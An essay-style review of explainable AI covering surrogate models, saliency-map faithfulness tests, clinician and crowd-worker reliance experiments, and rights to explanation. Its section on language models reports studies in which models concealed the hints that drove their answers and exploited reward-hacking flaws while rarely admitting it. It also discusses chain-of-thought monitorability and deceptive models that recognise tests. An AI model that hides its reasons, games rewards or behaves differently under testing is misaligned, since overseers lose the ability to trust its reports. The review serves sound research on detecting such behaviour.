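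### Rudin's argument about surrogates

A surrogate is a model built to mimic a black box. Rudin argues that if a surrogate matched the black box completely, people could use the surrogate instead and wouldn't need the original. An imperfect surrogate is wrong about the black box in some cases. For example, one that agrees with it 90% of the time is wrong about it 10% of the time. Since users can't tell which explanations are wrong, Rudin concludes that they can't trust the explanations or the black box.

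The first half works for a surrogate that covers every case, but not for LIME, whose linear model covers only the neighbourhood of one scan. Even if that model were perfectly faithful, the hospital would still need the classifier for the next patient.

The second half of Rudin's argument is too demanding as it stands. A blood test that is right 90% of the time is useful evidence, and an explanation that is right as often could be too. But laboratories can measure a blood test's accuracy by comparing it with a more reliable method, and a hospital usually has nothing to compare a saliency map with. Rudin's argument is strongest where nobody has measured how often the explanations are right.

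The 90% in the COMPAS example measures how often the surrogate gives the same output as the original. A surrogate can do that while using quite different features, so a high rate of agreement is poor evidence that it explains why the original produced those outputs.

Some philosophers think an imperfect surrogate can still give people understanding. Andrés Páez, for instance, compares surrogates with Newtonian physics, which is strictly false but lets an engineer understand why a bridge collapsed. Knoks and Raleigh, who review this debate in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, agree that simplification isn't a problem in itself. But they argue that an engineer knows what Newtonian physics leaves out and when it matters, whereas the user of a surrogate doesn't know how the network works and so can't tell what the surrogate has left out. This point seems to deserve more weight than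 Rudin's percentages, because it explains why a surrogate's errors are so hard to anticipate.

### Saliency maps of networks that had learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of trained image networks with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. This removed what the networks had learned, so a saliency map that depended on that learning should have changed completely.

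Two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, produced almost the same maps before and after the team randomised the model's layers. Plain gradients and ordinary Grad-CAM passed the test. Integrated gradients fell in between. Its map still showed the outline of a bird with several layers randomised, but the positive and negative values no longer matched the original ones.

In another test, the team trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised the labels but did no better than guessing on new images. Some of the maps still looked reasonable. The maps that failed resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without any trained network. People found them convincing because people look at the outlines of objects.

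Later work qualified these results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the images. When each image contained several objects and the task determined which one mattered, guided backpropagation also passed. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) found that methods' scores on the randomisation test differed from their scores when researchers cover parts of the image and see how the prediction changes. The 2018 result still shows that a saliency map can look right while containing almost no information about the network, but it is less useful for ranking methods.

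### The medical critiques of 2021

In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that current explanation methods can cause problems when doctors use them to make decisions about individual patients. They recommended thoroughly validating the AI model itself and advised against requiring explainability.

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues made a similar case to regulators. They criticised only post hoc explanations, not interpretable models. They said post hoc explanations produce "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the system works. They also noted that changing a few pixels can lead to a very different explanation, and that an approximate explanation may confuse an investigation into a mistake. They suggested letting doctors vary the inputs and see how the output changes. LIME does something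 similar internally, but here the doctor would see the classifier's real responses instead of a summary of them.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, defend explanations against both articles. They accept that the methods sometimes fail, but reply that every technology does. They say the objection about individual patients applies mainly to images, where a single pixel means nothing. If an explanation highlights a patient's blood glucose, a doctor knows what that refers to and can judge whether the explanation makes sense. They also argue that developers can use explanations to discard clinically implausible models before anyone pays for a trial.

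The distinction between images and records is good, but it concerns whether the doctor can understand the explanation. An explanation that names blood glucose may be clear and still unfaithful, as the COMPAS example shows. The argument about trials is stronger, because developers can follow up an explanation with experiments on the model, which a doctor in a busy clinic can't do.

### Newer tests of saliency maps

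Since 2021 researchers have tested newer methods and models, with mixed results. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) revisited a famous success of a saliency method, which revealed that a classifier recognised horses partly by a photographer's watermark. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs using three versions of the data. In the first, a watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about which animal was shown. The third had no watermarks.

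The first group of networks did use the watermark, since their area under the curve fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on images where it no longer indicated a dog. But five saliency methods highlighted the watermark about as strongly for all three groups, including networks that had never seen one in training. Whether the watermark was present in the test image accounted for more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the maps highlighted that area, and whether it had been informative in training accounted for at most 3%. The maps would therefore have suggested that a network depended on the watermark whether or not it did. Clark and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, which had done well in 2018.

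The attention maps of some medical language models are also a poor guide to which parts of an image affect the answer. These maps show how heavily the model weighted each part of the image while producing its answer. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) studied models that answer questions about chest X-rays. They divided each X-ray into 256 squares, covered them one at a time and recorded how the model's preference for its answer changed. In three versions of Google's MedGemma, squares that received more attention tended to matter slightly less, with correlations between −0.05 and −0.17. In another model, LLaVA-RAD, squares that received more attention tended to matter slightly more, but the model gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time.

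Sadanandan and Behzadan compared these models with two ordinary X-ray classifiers, whose Grad-CAM maps passed their location tests. The contrast is weaker than they suggest, because one classifier placed 20.9% of its map inside the area that radiologists had outlined, and the best of the language models' maps placed 21.4% there. The results from covering the squares are better evidence, since they measure what the model depends on. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* describes a study in which saliency maps located disease on chest X-rays less well than radiologists did. That finding calls for the same caution, because a map that misses the disease may be unfaithful, or it may accurately show that the network relied on the wrong part of the image.

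Tests of faithfulness can also mislead. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that aren't equivalent. One is to remove the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and see how far the prediction drops. Another is to keep only those parts. A third is to check that the importance scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a blank one. Some explanation methods pass this third test by design.

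Poolpol and colleagues show how much depends on the details. They trained a network on 792 breast MRI samples and then, on 116 others, removed patches in the order that each saliency method recommended. If a map is faithful, the network's confidence should fall quickly, so a low average is good:

| Order in which patches were removed | Patches painted black | Patches excluded from the calculation |
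|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |

When the team painted patches black, doing so in random order hurt the network's performance almost as much as following the best map. This is probably because the network had never seen black squares, so they disrupted its predictions wherever they were. When the team instead excluded patches from the network's calculation, all three methods beat random order, two of them by a clear margin. LIME's grey patches could cause the same problem as the black ones. The network in this study was right only 57% of the time when choosing among three categories, so the ranking of methods may not hold for better models.

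Some saliency methods give real information about some networks, so the early verdict that saliency maps don't work is too simple. But a hospital can't assume this is true of the method and network it has bought.

### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can explain its answer in words, and *reasoning models* write out a chain of thought before they answer. The steps in either text may not be the ones that led to the answer.

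Researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' chains of thought are faithful in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A, or a file that appeared to contain the answer key. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned the hint.

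Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than the faithful ones, and often gave elaborate reasons for the hinted answer. In a further experiment, the researchers trained models in environments where a flaw let them score points for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of the environments they mentioned it in under 2% of cases.

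A doctor who asked such a model for a treatment plan could read a page of sound medical reasoning and not learn that the plan followed a suggestion in the referral letter. But the hints in this test were simple enough for a model to use without writing out any steps. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (METR, 2025) used hints so complicated that models had to work through them in writing, and found that the models almost always revealed what they were doing. Written reasoning is better evidence of how a model reached its answer when the model can't do the task without it.

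Later work has moved from faithfulness to *monitorability*, which is how well someone who reads the reasoning can predict the behaviour that matters, such as cheating on a test. Reasoning can be useful for this without mentioning every influence. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) found that most of the leading models it tested, including GPT-5, were fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer reasoning usually helped. In September 2026, OpenAI reported lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning.

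### Looking inside the network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the calculations that produced a model's answer instead of asking the model to explain it. Their basic unit is the *feature*, a pattern of activity inside the network that corresponds to something people can name, such as Texas or an apology. A single artificial neuron usually takes part in many unrelated patterns, so researchers train a second network to break the activity down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

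A feature's name is only a hypothesis, because a feature that is active whenever Texas comes up might have no effect on the answer. To test the name, researchers *intervene*. They strengthen or suppress the feature while the model runs and see whether the output changes as they would expect from the name.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas were active between the prompt and the model's answer, "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the output changed to "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model identified the state first and then its capital, since a direct association between Dallas and Austin wouldn't produce that change.

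The same researchers found a case where a model explained its own working incorrectly. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit exactly. Asked how it had got 95, the model described adding the ones and carrying the one, the method taught in school. That is a correct way to add the numbers, but it was not how the model had added them.

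Rudin's dilemma applies here too, because the researchers traced these routes in a simplified replacement for the model. Their findings are more credible than LIME's because they also intervened in the original model. However, they said their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that interpretability research must advance quickly. Developers can't rule out that training has produced a tendency to deceive, and a model with that tendency may behave well in tests. Amodei wanted something like a brain scan that would reveal such problems directly. He thought extremely capable systems might arrive by 2026 or 2027, and set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

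In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, calls the research valuable but doubts that it can give high reliability by itself. The tools for finding features make errors and leave part of the network's activity unexplained, so deception may be present in that part even if researchers look for it and find none. He recommends interpretability as one of several safeguards, including behavioural tests and monitoring.

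Nanda's argument is hard to answer, because reassurance about a model requires showing that something is absent. But most of Amodei's case for urgency still holds. METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that behavioural tests are less useful when a model can recognise them. A tool that finds some hidden problems would also be worth having even if it missed others.

### When an explanation is evidence of reliability

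An explanation can reveal more about reliability than an accuracy figure does. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort messages from internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "atheism". It classified 94% of the held-out test messages correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the "atheism" class.

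The team then tested the classifier on websites about the two subjects, where its accuracy was 57.3%. A second version, trained without many of the misleading words, was less accurate on the held-back messages (88.6%) but more accurate on the websites (69.0%). Someone who chose between them by their accuracy on the held-back messages would have picked the one that did worse on the websites.

This worked because there was some independent evidence that LIME's explanations were faithful on text, and because anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. But an explanation of a chess move or a protein's shape may be entirely faithful without helping the reader tell whether the output is right.

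Explanations are also better at lowering confidence than at raising it. A faithful explanation that points to a metal clip gives the radiologist reason to doubt the flag. She learns less from one that points to the mass, because the network may be misreading it and an unfaithful method would often have pointed there too. Even when an explanation is sensible, she can learn how often the classifier is wrong only from its record.

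Durán's definition of transparency already requires a person to have reasons to believe the algorithm followed the path that an explanation describes. In practice, those reasons must come from testing the explanation method on the kind of model and data in question. A manufacturer could adapt Clark and colleagues' test on cats and dogs to breast scans by training one copy of the network on scans where a small marker appears with cancer and another on scans where the marker is unrelated to cancer, then checking whether the maps differ. If they don't, the hospital should not treat a red patch on a mass as a reason to believe the flag.

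## How people use explanations and accuracy figures

A hospital can test its classifier thoroughly, check that the explanations are faithful, and still get poor decisions, because a radiologist may follow a wrong flag or dismiss a correct one. Researchers have run many experiments on how people use AI advice, and most give little reason to think that explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

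### Overreliance, underreliance and appropriate reliance

*Overreliance* is accepting an AI output that is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting one that is right. *Appropriate reliance* means avoiding both errors. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note that people often fail to do this and that explanations have rarely brought the expected benefit.

Suppose a radiologist is right about 80% of scans and a classifier about 90%. There are two possible answers for each scan, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 scans, the expected results are:

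| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist right | 72 | 8 |
| Radiologist wrong | 18 | 2 |

She and the classifier disagree about 26 of the 100 scans. She is right about 8 of these, and the classifier is right about 18. Of the other 74, both get 72 right and 2 wrong. If she always follows the classifier, she gets 90 right. If she could tell who was right in every disagreement, she would get 98. If she keeps her own answer in 72% of disagreements, regardless of who is right, she gets about 83: the 72 they agree on correctly, plus 5.8 of the 8 and 5.0 of the 18. That is a little better than the 80 she would get alone and much worse than the classifier's 90.

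According to *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), a person and an AI together beat the AI alone only if the person, by overruling the AI, corrects more of its answers than she makes wrong. In the example, keeping 72% of her correct answers corrects 5.8 of the AI's errors, so she must overrule it on fewer than 5.8 of the 18 scans where it is right and she is wrong. She would have to give way in more than 68% of the disagreements where she is wrong, while giving way in only 28% of those where she is right. Unless she can tell these two kinds of disagreement apart about that well, she should follow the classifier.

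The figure of 98 is also optimistic, because scans that are hard for the classifier are often hard for the radiologist too. If the radiologist misread every scan that the classifier misread, even a perfect choice between their answers would give only 90.

The term "overreliance" can therefore be misleading. Someone who always follows the classifier accepts all its errors, so her overreliance is 100%, but she makes half as many mistakes as she would alone. If she can't tell which outputs are wrong, always following it is the sensible policy.

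Researchers measure overreliance in different ways. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) count every wrong AI prediction that a person accepts. Schemmer and colleagues ask for the person's own answer first and count only the cases where the person switches from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one. Their measure leaves out mistakes the person would have made anyway.

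### Buijsman's argument from outcomes

London and others who put accuracy first usually argue from outcomes. Buijsman argues that outcomes give them a reason to want explanations too:

1. What matters is how good the final decisions are. (Buijsman grants this for the sake of argument.)
2. In high-stakes settings, a person usually stands between the AI's output and the decision.
3. Without explanations, people often follow the AI when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right, so a more accurate system may not lead to better decisions.
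4. Good explanations would make it easier to see whether an output is right.
5. So even someone who cares only about outcomes has a reason to want explanations.

Buijsman concedes that an opaque system may still improve final decisions. If it does, outcomes give no reason to replace it with a less accurate process that people can explain. AI-supported breast screening may be an example, judging by the MASAI trial. He doubts that such successes will be common where people must either follow an output or openly disagree with it. He would rather give AI a role further from the final decision.

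London's side could also reply that, for someone who cares only about outcomes, the worked example might support taking the radiologist out of the decision. Her interventions reduce accuracy from 90% to 83%, and removing her would be cheaper than explaining the classifier to her. In the second step of his argument, Buijsman assumes that she stays, so the argument depends on there being good reasons to keep her. There are such reasons, including that she could notice if the classifier started to recall far too many women.

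Much now rests on steps 3 and 4, which are claims about how people behave.

### What people do with an accuracy figure

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports an experiment in which 1,994 online workers predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. Each worker made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer. The researchers told some workers that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data and gave others no accuracy figure, but showed everyone the same predictions.

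Workers told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than other workers did. Halfway through, the researchers told everyone their own score and the model's, which was 80%. After that, the stated accuracy had much less effect, accounting for 1.4% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer, down from about 6%.

In a second experiment, some workers learned halfway through that the model had been right only 55% of the time. From then on, it made no detectable difference whether the researchers had originally told them its accuracy was 60% or 90%. A third experiment, with 1,042 workers, confirmed that people follow a model more when they have seen it do well, whatever its stated accuracy.

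So people respond to a performance record in the right direction, but not by much. Buijsman gives the agreement rates before feedback as 81% for workers who heard 95% and 75% for workers who heard 60%. A gap of 35 percentage points in accuracy moved their behaviour by six. (Many of those agreements would have happened without any advice, which accounts for part of the small difference.)

The radiologist also can't tell from a single accuracy figure which flags are wrong. A well-calibrated confidence score for each scan could help. But Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, found that whether people followed a model generally depended more on its stated and observed accuracy than on its confidence.

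An AI's very good record can also make people careless. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) explains that they had to judge the applicants' ability in maths, and that the data came from an international test of adult skills. According to Buijsman's account, recruiters with an 85% accurate AI did worse than those with a 75% accurate one. Those with the better AI spent less time on the task and clicked less.

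Experienced recruiters did better than others with the weaker AI but worse with the stronger one, because they were more inclined to think for themselves. So some people failed because they paid too little attention, and others because they overruled a system that was better than they were. The experiment is good support for Buijsman's third step, but it doesn't show that explanations would have made anyone pay more attention.

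### The hotel reviews

Buijsman misreads his main example of underreliance, an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people had to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. He presents it as a case where an AI with 86% accuracy brought no benefit because people mostly stuck to their own answers.

The AI was right on 86% of reviews overall. But the researchers wanted to see how people handle bad advice, so they selected reviews on which the AI was right exactly half the time. Each of the 199 participants judged 16 of these reviews, first alone and then with the AI's verdict. For about half of the participants, LIME also highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI.

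| | Verdict only | Verdict with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Switched to the correct answer when the AI was right | 29.6% | 38.9% |

Following the AI every time would have given a score of 50%, which is worse than the participants managed alone, so they were not rejecting a good system when they stuck to their own answers.

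More important for Buijsman's argument, people in the experiment who saw only the verdict kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements when they were right and in 70% when they were wrong. These figures are so close that they suggest a general reluctance to switch more than an ability to recognise wrong advice, though Schemmer and colleagues take the first figure as a sign of that ability.

The highlighted words helped a little. People with highlighting kept 69% of their correct answers but only 61% of their wrong ones. The evidence for this improvement is borderline (p = 0.05), and the two groups differed significantly in how much their accuracy changed but not in their final accuracy. People are barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so they may have learned something about the task from the highlighting, such as which words fakers tend to use.

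Accuracy figures may be better than heat-map highlighting at helping people decide when to follow an AI. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed an earlier experiment on hotel reviews and separated the loss from following the AI too much or too little overall from the loss from following it on the wrong cases. The first loss was similar for people who saw a heat map and people who knew the model's accuracy, but the second was smaller for those who knew the accuracy. Someone who knows that an AI is right nine times in ten can accept its answer unless she is more than 90% sure of her own, whereas a heat map gives her no figure to compare her confidence with.

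### Mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues studied whether explanations fail because people avoid the effort of checking them whatever the benefit, or because checking them isn't worth the effort. They asked online workers to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the answer was wrong, the route went through a wall.

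In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted route made no detectable difference on small and medium mazes. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers and got more mazes right.

The next study replaced the highlighted line with written directions, such as "left, up, right". These describe the same route but are tedious to follow across a big maze. People with written directions accepted more wrong answers than people with the highlighted line, and no fewer than people without any explanation. When the researchers instead coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, though with so few people the true rate may not be zero.

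Money helped too. In a study of 114 people, a bonus of 50 cents for each correct maze led to less overreliance than a bonus of one cent. (Yin and colleagues found no effect from a ten-cent bonus. But their workers had no easy way to check a prediction about romance, however much they wanted the money.)

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the risk of being wrong. An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. An explanation that shows the route through a small maze can't do this, because solving the maze takes hardly any longer than tracing the route.

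This experiment is the clearest evidence that explanations can help, and Buijsman relies on it for his fourth step. But a highlighted route is an unusual explanation. If the line reaches an exit without crossing a wall, that exit is correct, so the line would be just as useful if it didn't reflect the AI's calculations at all. The experiment therefore supports giving people something they can check, which is different from telling them how the system works.

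A red patch on a breast scan doesn't prove anything the way the line does, but it can make checking easier if it leads the radiologist to a mass she had overlooked.

### Clinicians with a biased model

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues published a study in the medical journal *JAMA* that was more realistic than asking crowd workers to solve mazes. They asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose the cause of patients' acute respiratory failure from case descriptions and chest X-rays. Without a model's help, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A standard model improved their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when it came with a heat map as an explanation.

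The researchers also built deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. These models reduced the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. The heat maps should have revealed the bias, because they highlighted areas unrelated to the diagnosis, but accuracy still fell by 9.1 points when clinicians saw them. The difference of about two points could easily be due to chance.

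This is a serious problem for the idea that explanations let doctors catch a model's errors, because these clinicians mostly did not treat an absurd heat map as a warning. The survey used written cases, and the clinicians might be more careful with a real patient, but they would also be busier.

### The average over many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Adding a person tended to reduce performance when the AI was better, while the combination tended to beat both when the person was better. Combinations did worse on decisions than on creating content such as text or images. Whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference to how well the combinations performed.

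The radiologist in the worked example fits this pattern, since her 83% accuracy with the classifier lies between her 80% without it and the classifier's 90%. The average supports Buijsman's claim that much of a system's accuracy is lost before the final decision. It gives less support to his stronger claim that this loss often makes outcomes worse overall, at least if the alternative is a person without AI.

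### Language models

Most experiments so far have used small classifiers or simulated systems. Language models differ in that their explanations are fluent and their mistakes are often hard to spot.

Buijsman describes a 2023 study in which 758 management consultants did two kinds of work, some of them using GPT-4 and the others working without AI. At inventing products, where the model was strong, the consultants with GPT-4 did 40% better than those without. On a business problem where the model lacked some of the context, they did 23% worse. A short training session widened this gap, which was 29% for consultants who had the training and 16% for those who did not.

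He also reports an experiment by Spatola (2024) in which people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave one group only answers and the other group answers with explanations. The answers-only group relied on the chatbot more, and kept relying on it just as much when its accuracy dropped partway through. Those who had relied on it most did worst. Explanations seem to have kept people somewhat more alert, perhaps because they were reading the reasoning and not just copying the answer.

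Newer work is less encouraging. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested written explanations with a system that bases its advice on several types of input. The explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when people saw one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when the advice was broken down. But when the AI was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could be due to chance. According to the paper, these results don't justify concluding that the explanations helped people distinguish right advice from wrong. The explanations probably made people slightly more willing to follow the AI, which increases appropriate reliance if the AI is usually right.

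*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who reported relying more on the AI also tended to use its explanations more, while people who used the evidence behind those explanations tended to report relying on the AI less. The correlations are small and don't show what caused what. People may look at the evidence because they are already sceptical, or they may become sceptical after looking at it.

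### Why most explanations have not helped

Some people surely ignore explanations, but explanations often change behaviour in ways that aren't useful. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people accepted 62.0% of wrong recommendations when given no explanation, 62.5% when the explanation listed the important features, and 70.9% when it forecast what each option would lead to.

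Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that suggests inattention is not the whole problem. It tested *cognitive forcing*, which tries to make people pay attention, for example by making them wait before they see the AI's explanation. This reduced overreliance, but people also rejected more of the correct advice. They performed best under the conditions they liked and trusted least.

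Buijsman is inclined to think instead that the explanations don't inform anyone. He points to studies in which people who had seen explanations were no better at predicting what the system would do with new inputs. He argues that if people hadn't understood the system, the experiments provide little evidence about what real understanding would achieve. He also takes the failure of feature lists as evidence against Krishnan's suggestion that knowing which features a system considered is enough to reconcile its judgement with a person's.

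He is probably right about many saliency maps, because they often fail tests of faithfulness. But his position could become impossible to refute, since any explanation that doesn't help can be dismissed as not a real one. Researchers could avoid this by testing first whether people can predict what the system will do, and then whether those who can do so make better decisions with it. Understanding may also not be enough, since even a faithful explanation can leave open whether the output is right.

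The third answer is that checking takes too much effort, and the maze experiments support it. The written directions and the highlighted line contained the same information, and people could have used either to catch every error. Only the effort of checking differed, and overreliance changed with it. This is better evidence than comparisons between studies, because the experiments varied one thing at a time.

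The effort of checking also explains much of what is right in the other two answers. Skipping an explanation is reasonable when checking it takes as long as doing the task. Studying an uninformative explanation closely doesn't make checking any easier. This would explain why *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found no benefit from listing important features, showing similar examples or doing both, since none of these lets a person confirm an answer quickly.

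The clinicians with biased models fit the pattern less well, since they could see at a glance which area a heat map highlighted. But they also had to know that a highlighted patch in the wrong place meant the model was unreliable, and then make the diagnosis without its help.

This suggests that when a language model proposes a treatment plan, links to the relevant passages in the patient's notes and in a treatment guideline would help a doctor more than another paragraph of reasoning. The doctor can open a link and check whether the guideline recommends the drug. The links would not explain how the model arrived at its plan, but the doctor doesn't need to know that to make this check.

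### What the public says it wants

In a study published in 2021, two British citizens' juries of 18 people each weighed accuracy against explanations in four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, screening job applicants and deciding which offenders should go to a rehabilitation programme. The jurors preferred accuracy in the two medical cases. In the other two, they valued explanations as much as accuracy or more. They reasoned, among other things, that explanations could help people improve their chances next time and could reveal bias.

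In a series of studies, Nussberger and colleagues (2022) surveyed members of the public and found that they liked interpretable AI in general, and thought interpretability mattered most when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But when people had to choose between interpretability and accuracy, they put accuracy first in those same situations.

The two studies agree about medicine but are harder to reconcile on hiring and criminal justice, since jobs are scarce too and a criminal case has high stakes. The jurors had time to hear evidence and argue with each other, which may have made them think more about the person affected by the decision. It is also unclear how often anyone has to choose between explainability and accuracy. Screening job applicants, for example, usually involves the kind of tabular data on which readable models tend to be about as accurate as opaque ones.

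Patients who choose a more accurate diagnostic program over one that explains itself presumably want the right diagnosis, and that depends on how often the doctor and the program, working together, reach it. Their preference for accuracy is therefore weaker evidence against explanations than it appears.

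## What is owed to the people a decision affects

Most of the arguments so far have concerned the person who makes a decision. But the citizens' juries wanted explanations partly because the person who receives a decision could use the explanation to do better next time. It is easiest to judge whether recipients have their own claim to an explanation when accuracy is not in dispute.

Suppose two banks use different AI systems to decide on 1,000 similar loan applications each. Each system refuses 200 people, 40 of whom would have repaid the loan. The first bank gives its reasons for each refusal, while the second says only that it has refused. If the second bank refuses a woman, there is a one-in-five chance that it is wrong about her, the same as at the first bank. Does she still have a complaint against the second bank?

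If only outcomes matter, she does not. Buijsman links this answer to the philosopher John Rawls's account of imperfect procedural justice, in which a procedure is just if it gets the right result often enough, and a single decision is justified if it comes from a just procedure applied consistently. The usual example is a criminal trial. But courts also let defendants speak in their own defence, and Meyerson and Mackenzie, whom Buijsman quotes, hold that justice requires this even when the court would reach the right verdict without it.

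### Informed self-advocacy

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people like the refused applicant do have a complaint. One of her examples is a complex, proprietary model that schools in Washington, D.C., used to identify poor teachers. Teachers lost their jobs and could not find anyone who could tell them why. Vredenburgh thinks they also lost the ability to engage in *informed self-advocacy*, which means speaking up for one's interests and pursuing them within an institution's rules. People do this when they give their views on what the rules should be, adjust their behaviour to them, or get mistakes corrected.

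She treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. Such a limit has to protect an important and widespread interest, protect it better than the alternatives would, and come at a tolerable cost. Her argument is:

1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy wherever they depend on a hierarchical institution that they can't reasonably avoid.
2. Opaque decisions threaten that interest.
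3. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information do.
4. Institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.
5. So people have a right to explanations from these institutions.

The third premise is the least obvious, because evidence of unfairness might seem to be enough. Vredenburgh responds with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest score, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, so the score was evidence of possible discrimination, and his father filed a complaint. But his father was a retired lawyer, and few people would know what to do with a bare test score. Nor would most people know how to object to an employer who rejected them over their credit rating, unless someone told them that the employer took the rating as a sign of trustworthiness.

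Vredenburgh asks the bank for its rules, its reasons for them, and what people can generally do to satisfy them, rather than for a trace of how its system arrived at one refusal. She gives the example of an Australian system that checked for overpaid welfare benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in six months and claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, even when she had no work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could show that their debts were mistaken without knowing how the system had handled their own file.

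That worked because the method fitted into one sentence. A neural network that scores loan applications has no such rule to publish. Vredenburgh suggests describing it with a simpler model that gives similar outputs, and she calls such explanations "both possible and cheap". This is the weakest part of her case, because checking that an explanation is faithful is not easy or cheap. A simple model can match a system's outputs while using different features, as Rudin's discussion of COMPAS showed, and Vredenburgh says that false explanations are useless or harmful.

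Her fallback applies to high-stakes decisions that impose a harm or withhold something people are entitled to. For these, she would forbid opaque procedures that leave people unable to learn how to meet the rules. She counts credit as an entitlement, so the silent bank would have to explain its rules or find another system. She would also have institutions provide free experts, much as welfare offices have caseworkers, because most people can't use an explanation without help.

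### Autonomy

In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) imagines a government that uses a program called GOV-1 to choose people for all its posts. It picks better candidates than any team of people or any rival program. Rejected applicants can ask for a review that doesn't use AI, and the government is accountable for mistakes. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers on its questionnaire, so a student who wants a government job can't tell whether she should work for higher grades, join an exchange programme or keep her role in the student union.

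Vaassen uses "autonomy" to mean the ability to shape one's life according to one's plans and goals. People can do this only if they know what influences the decisions their plans depend on. An opaque system hides those influences, so using one for life-changing decisions undermines people's autonomy, however accurate and fair the system is.

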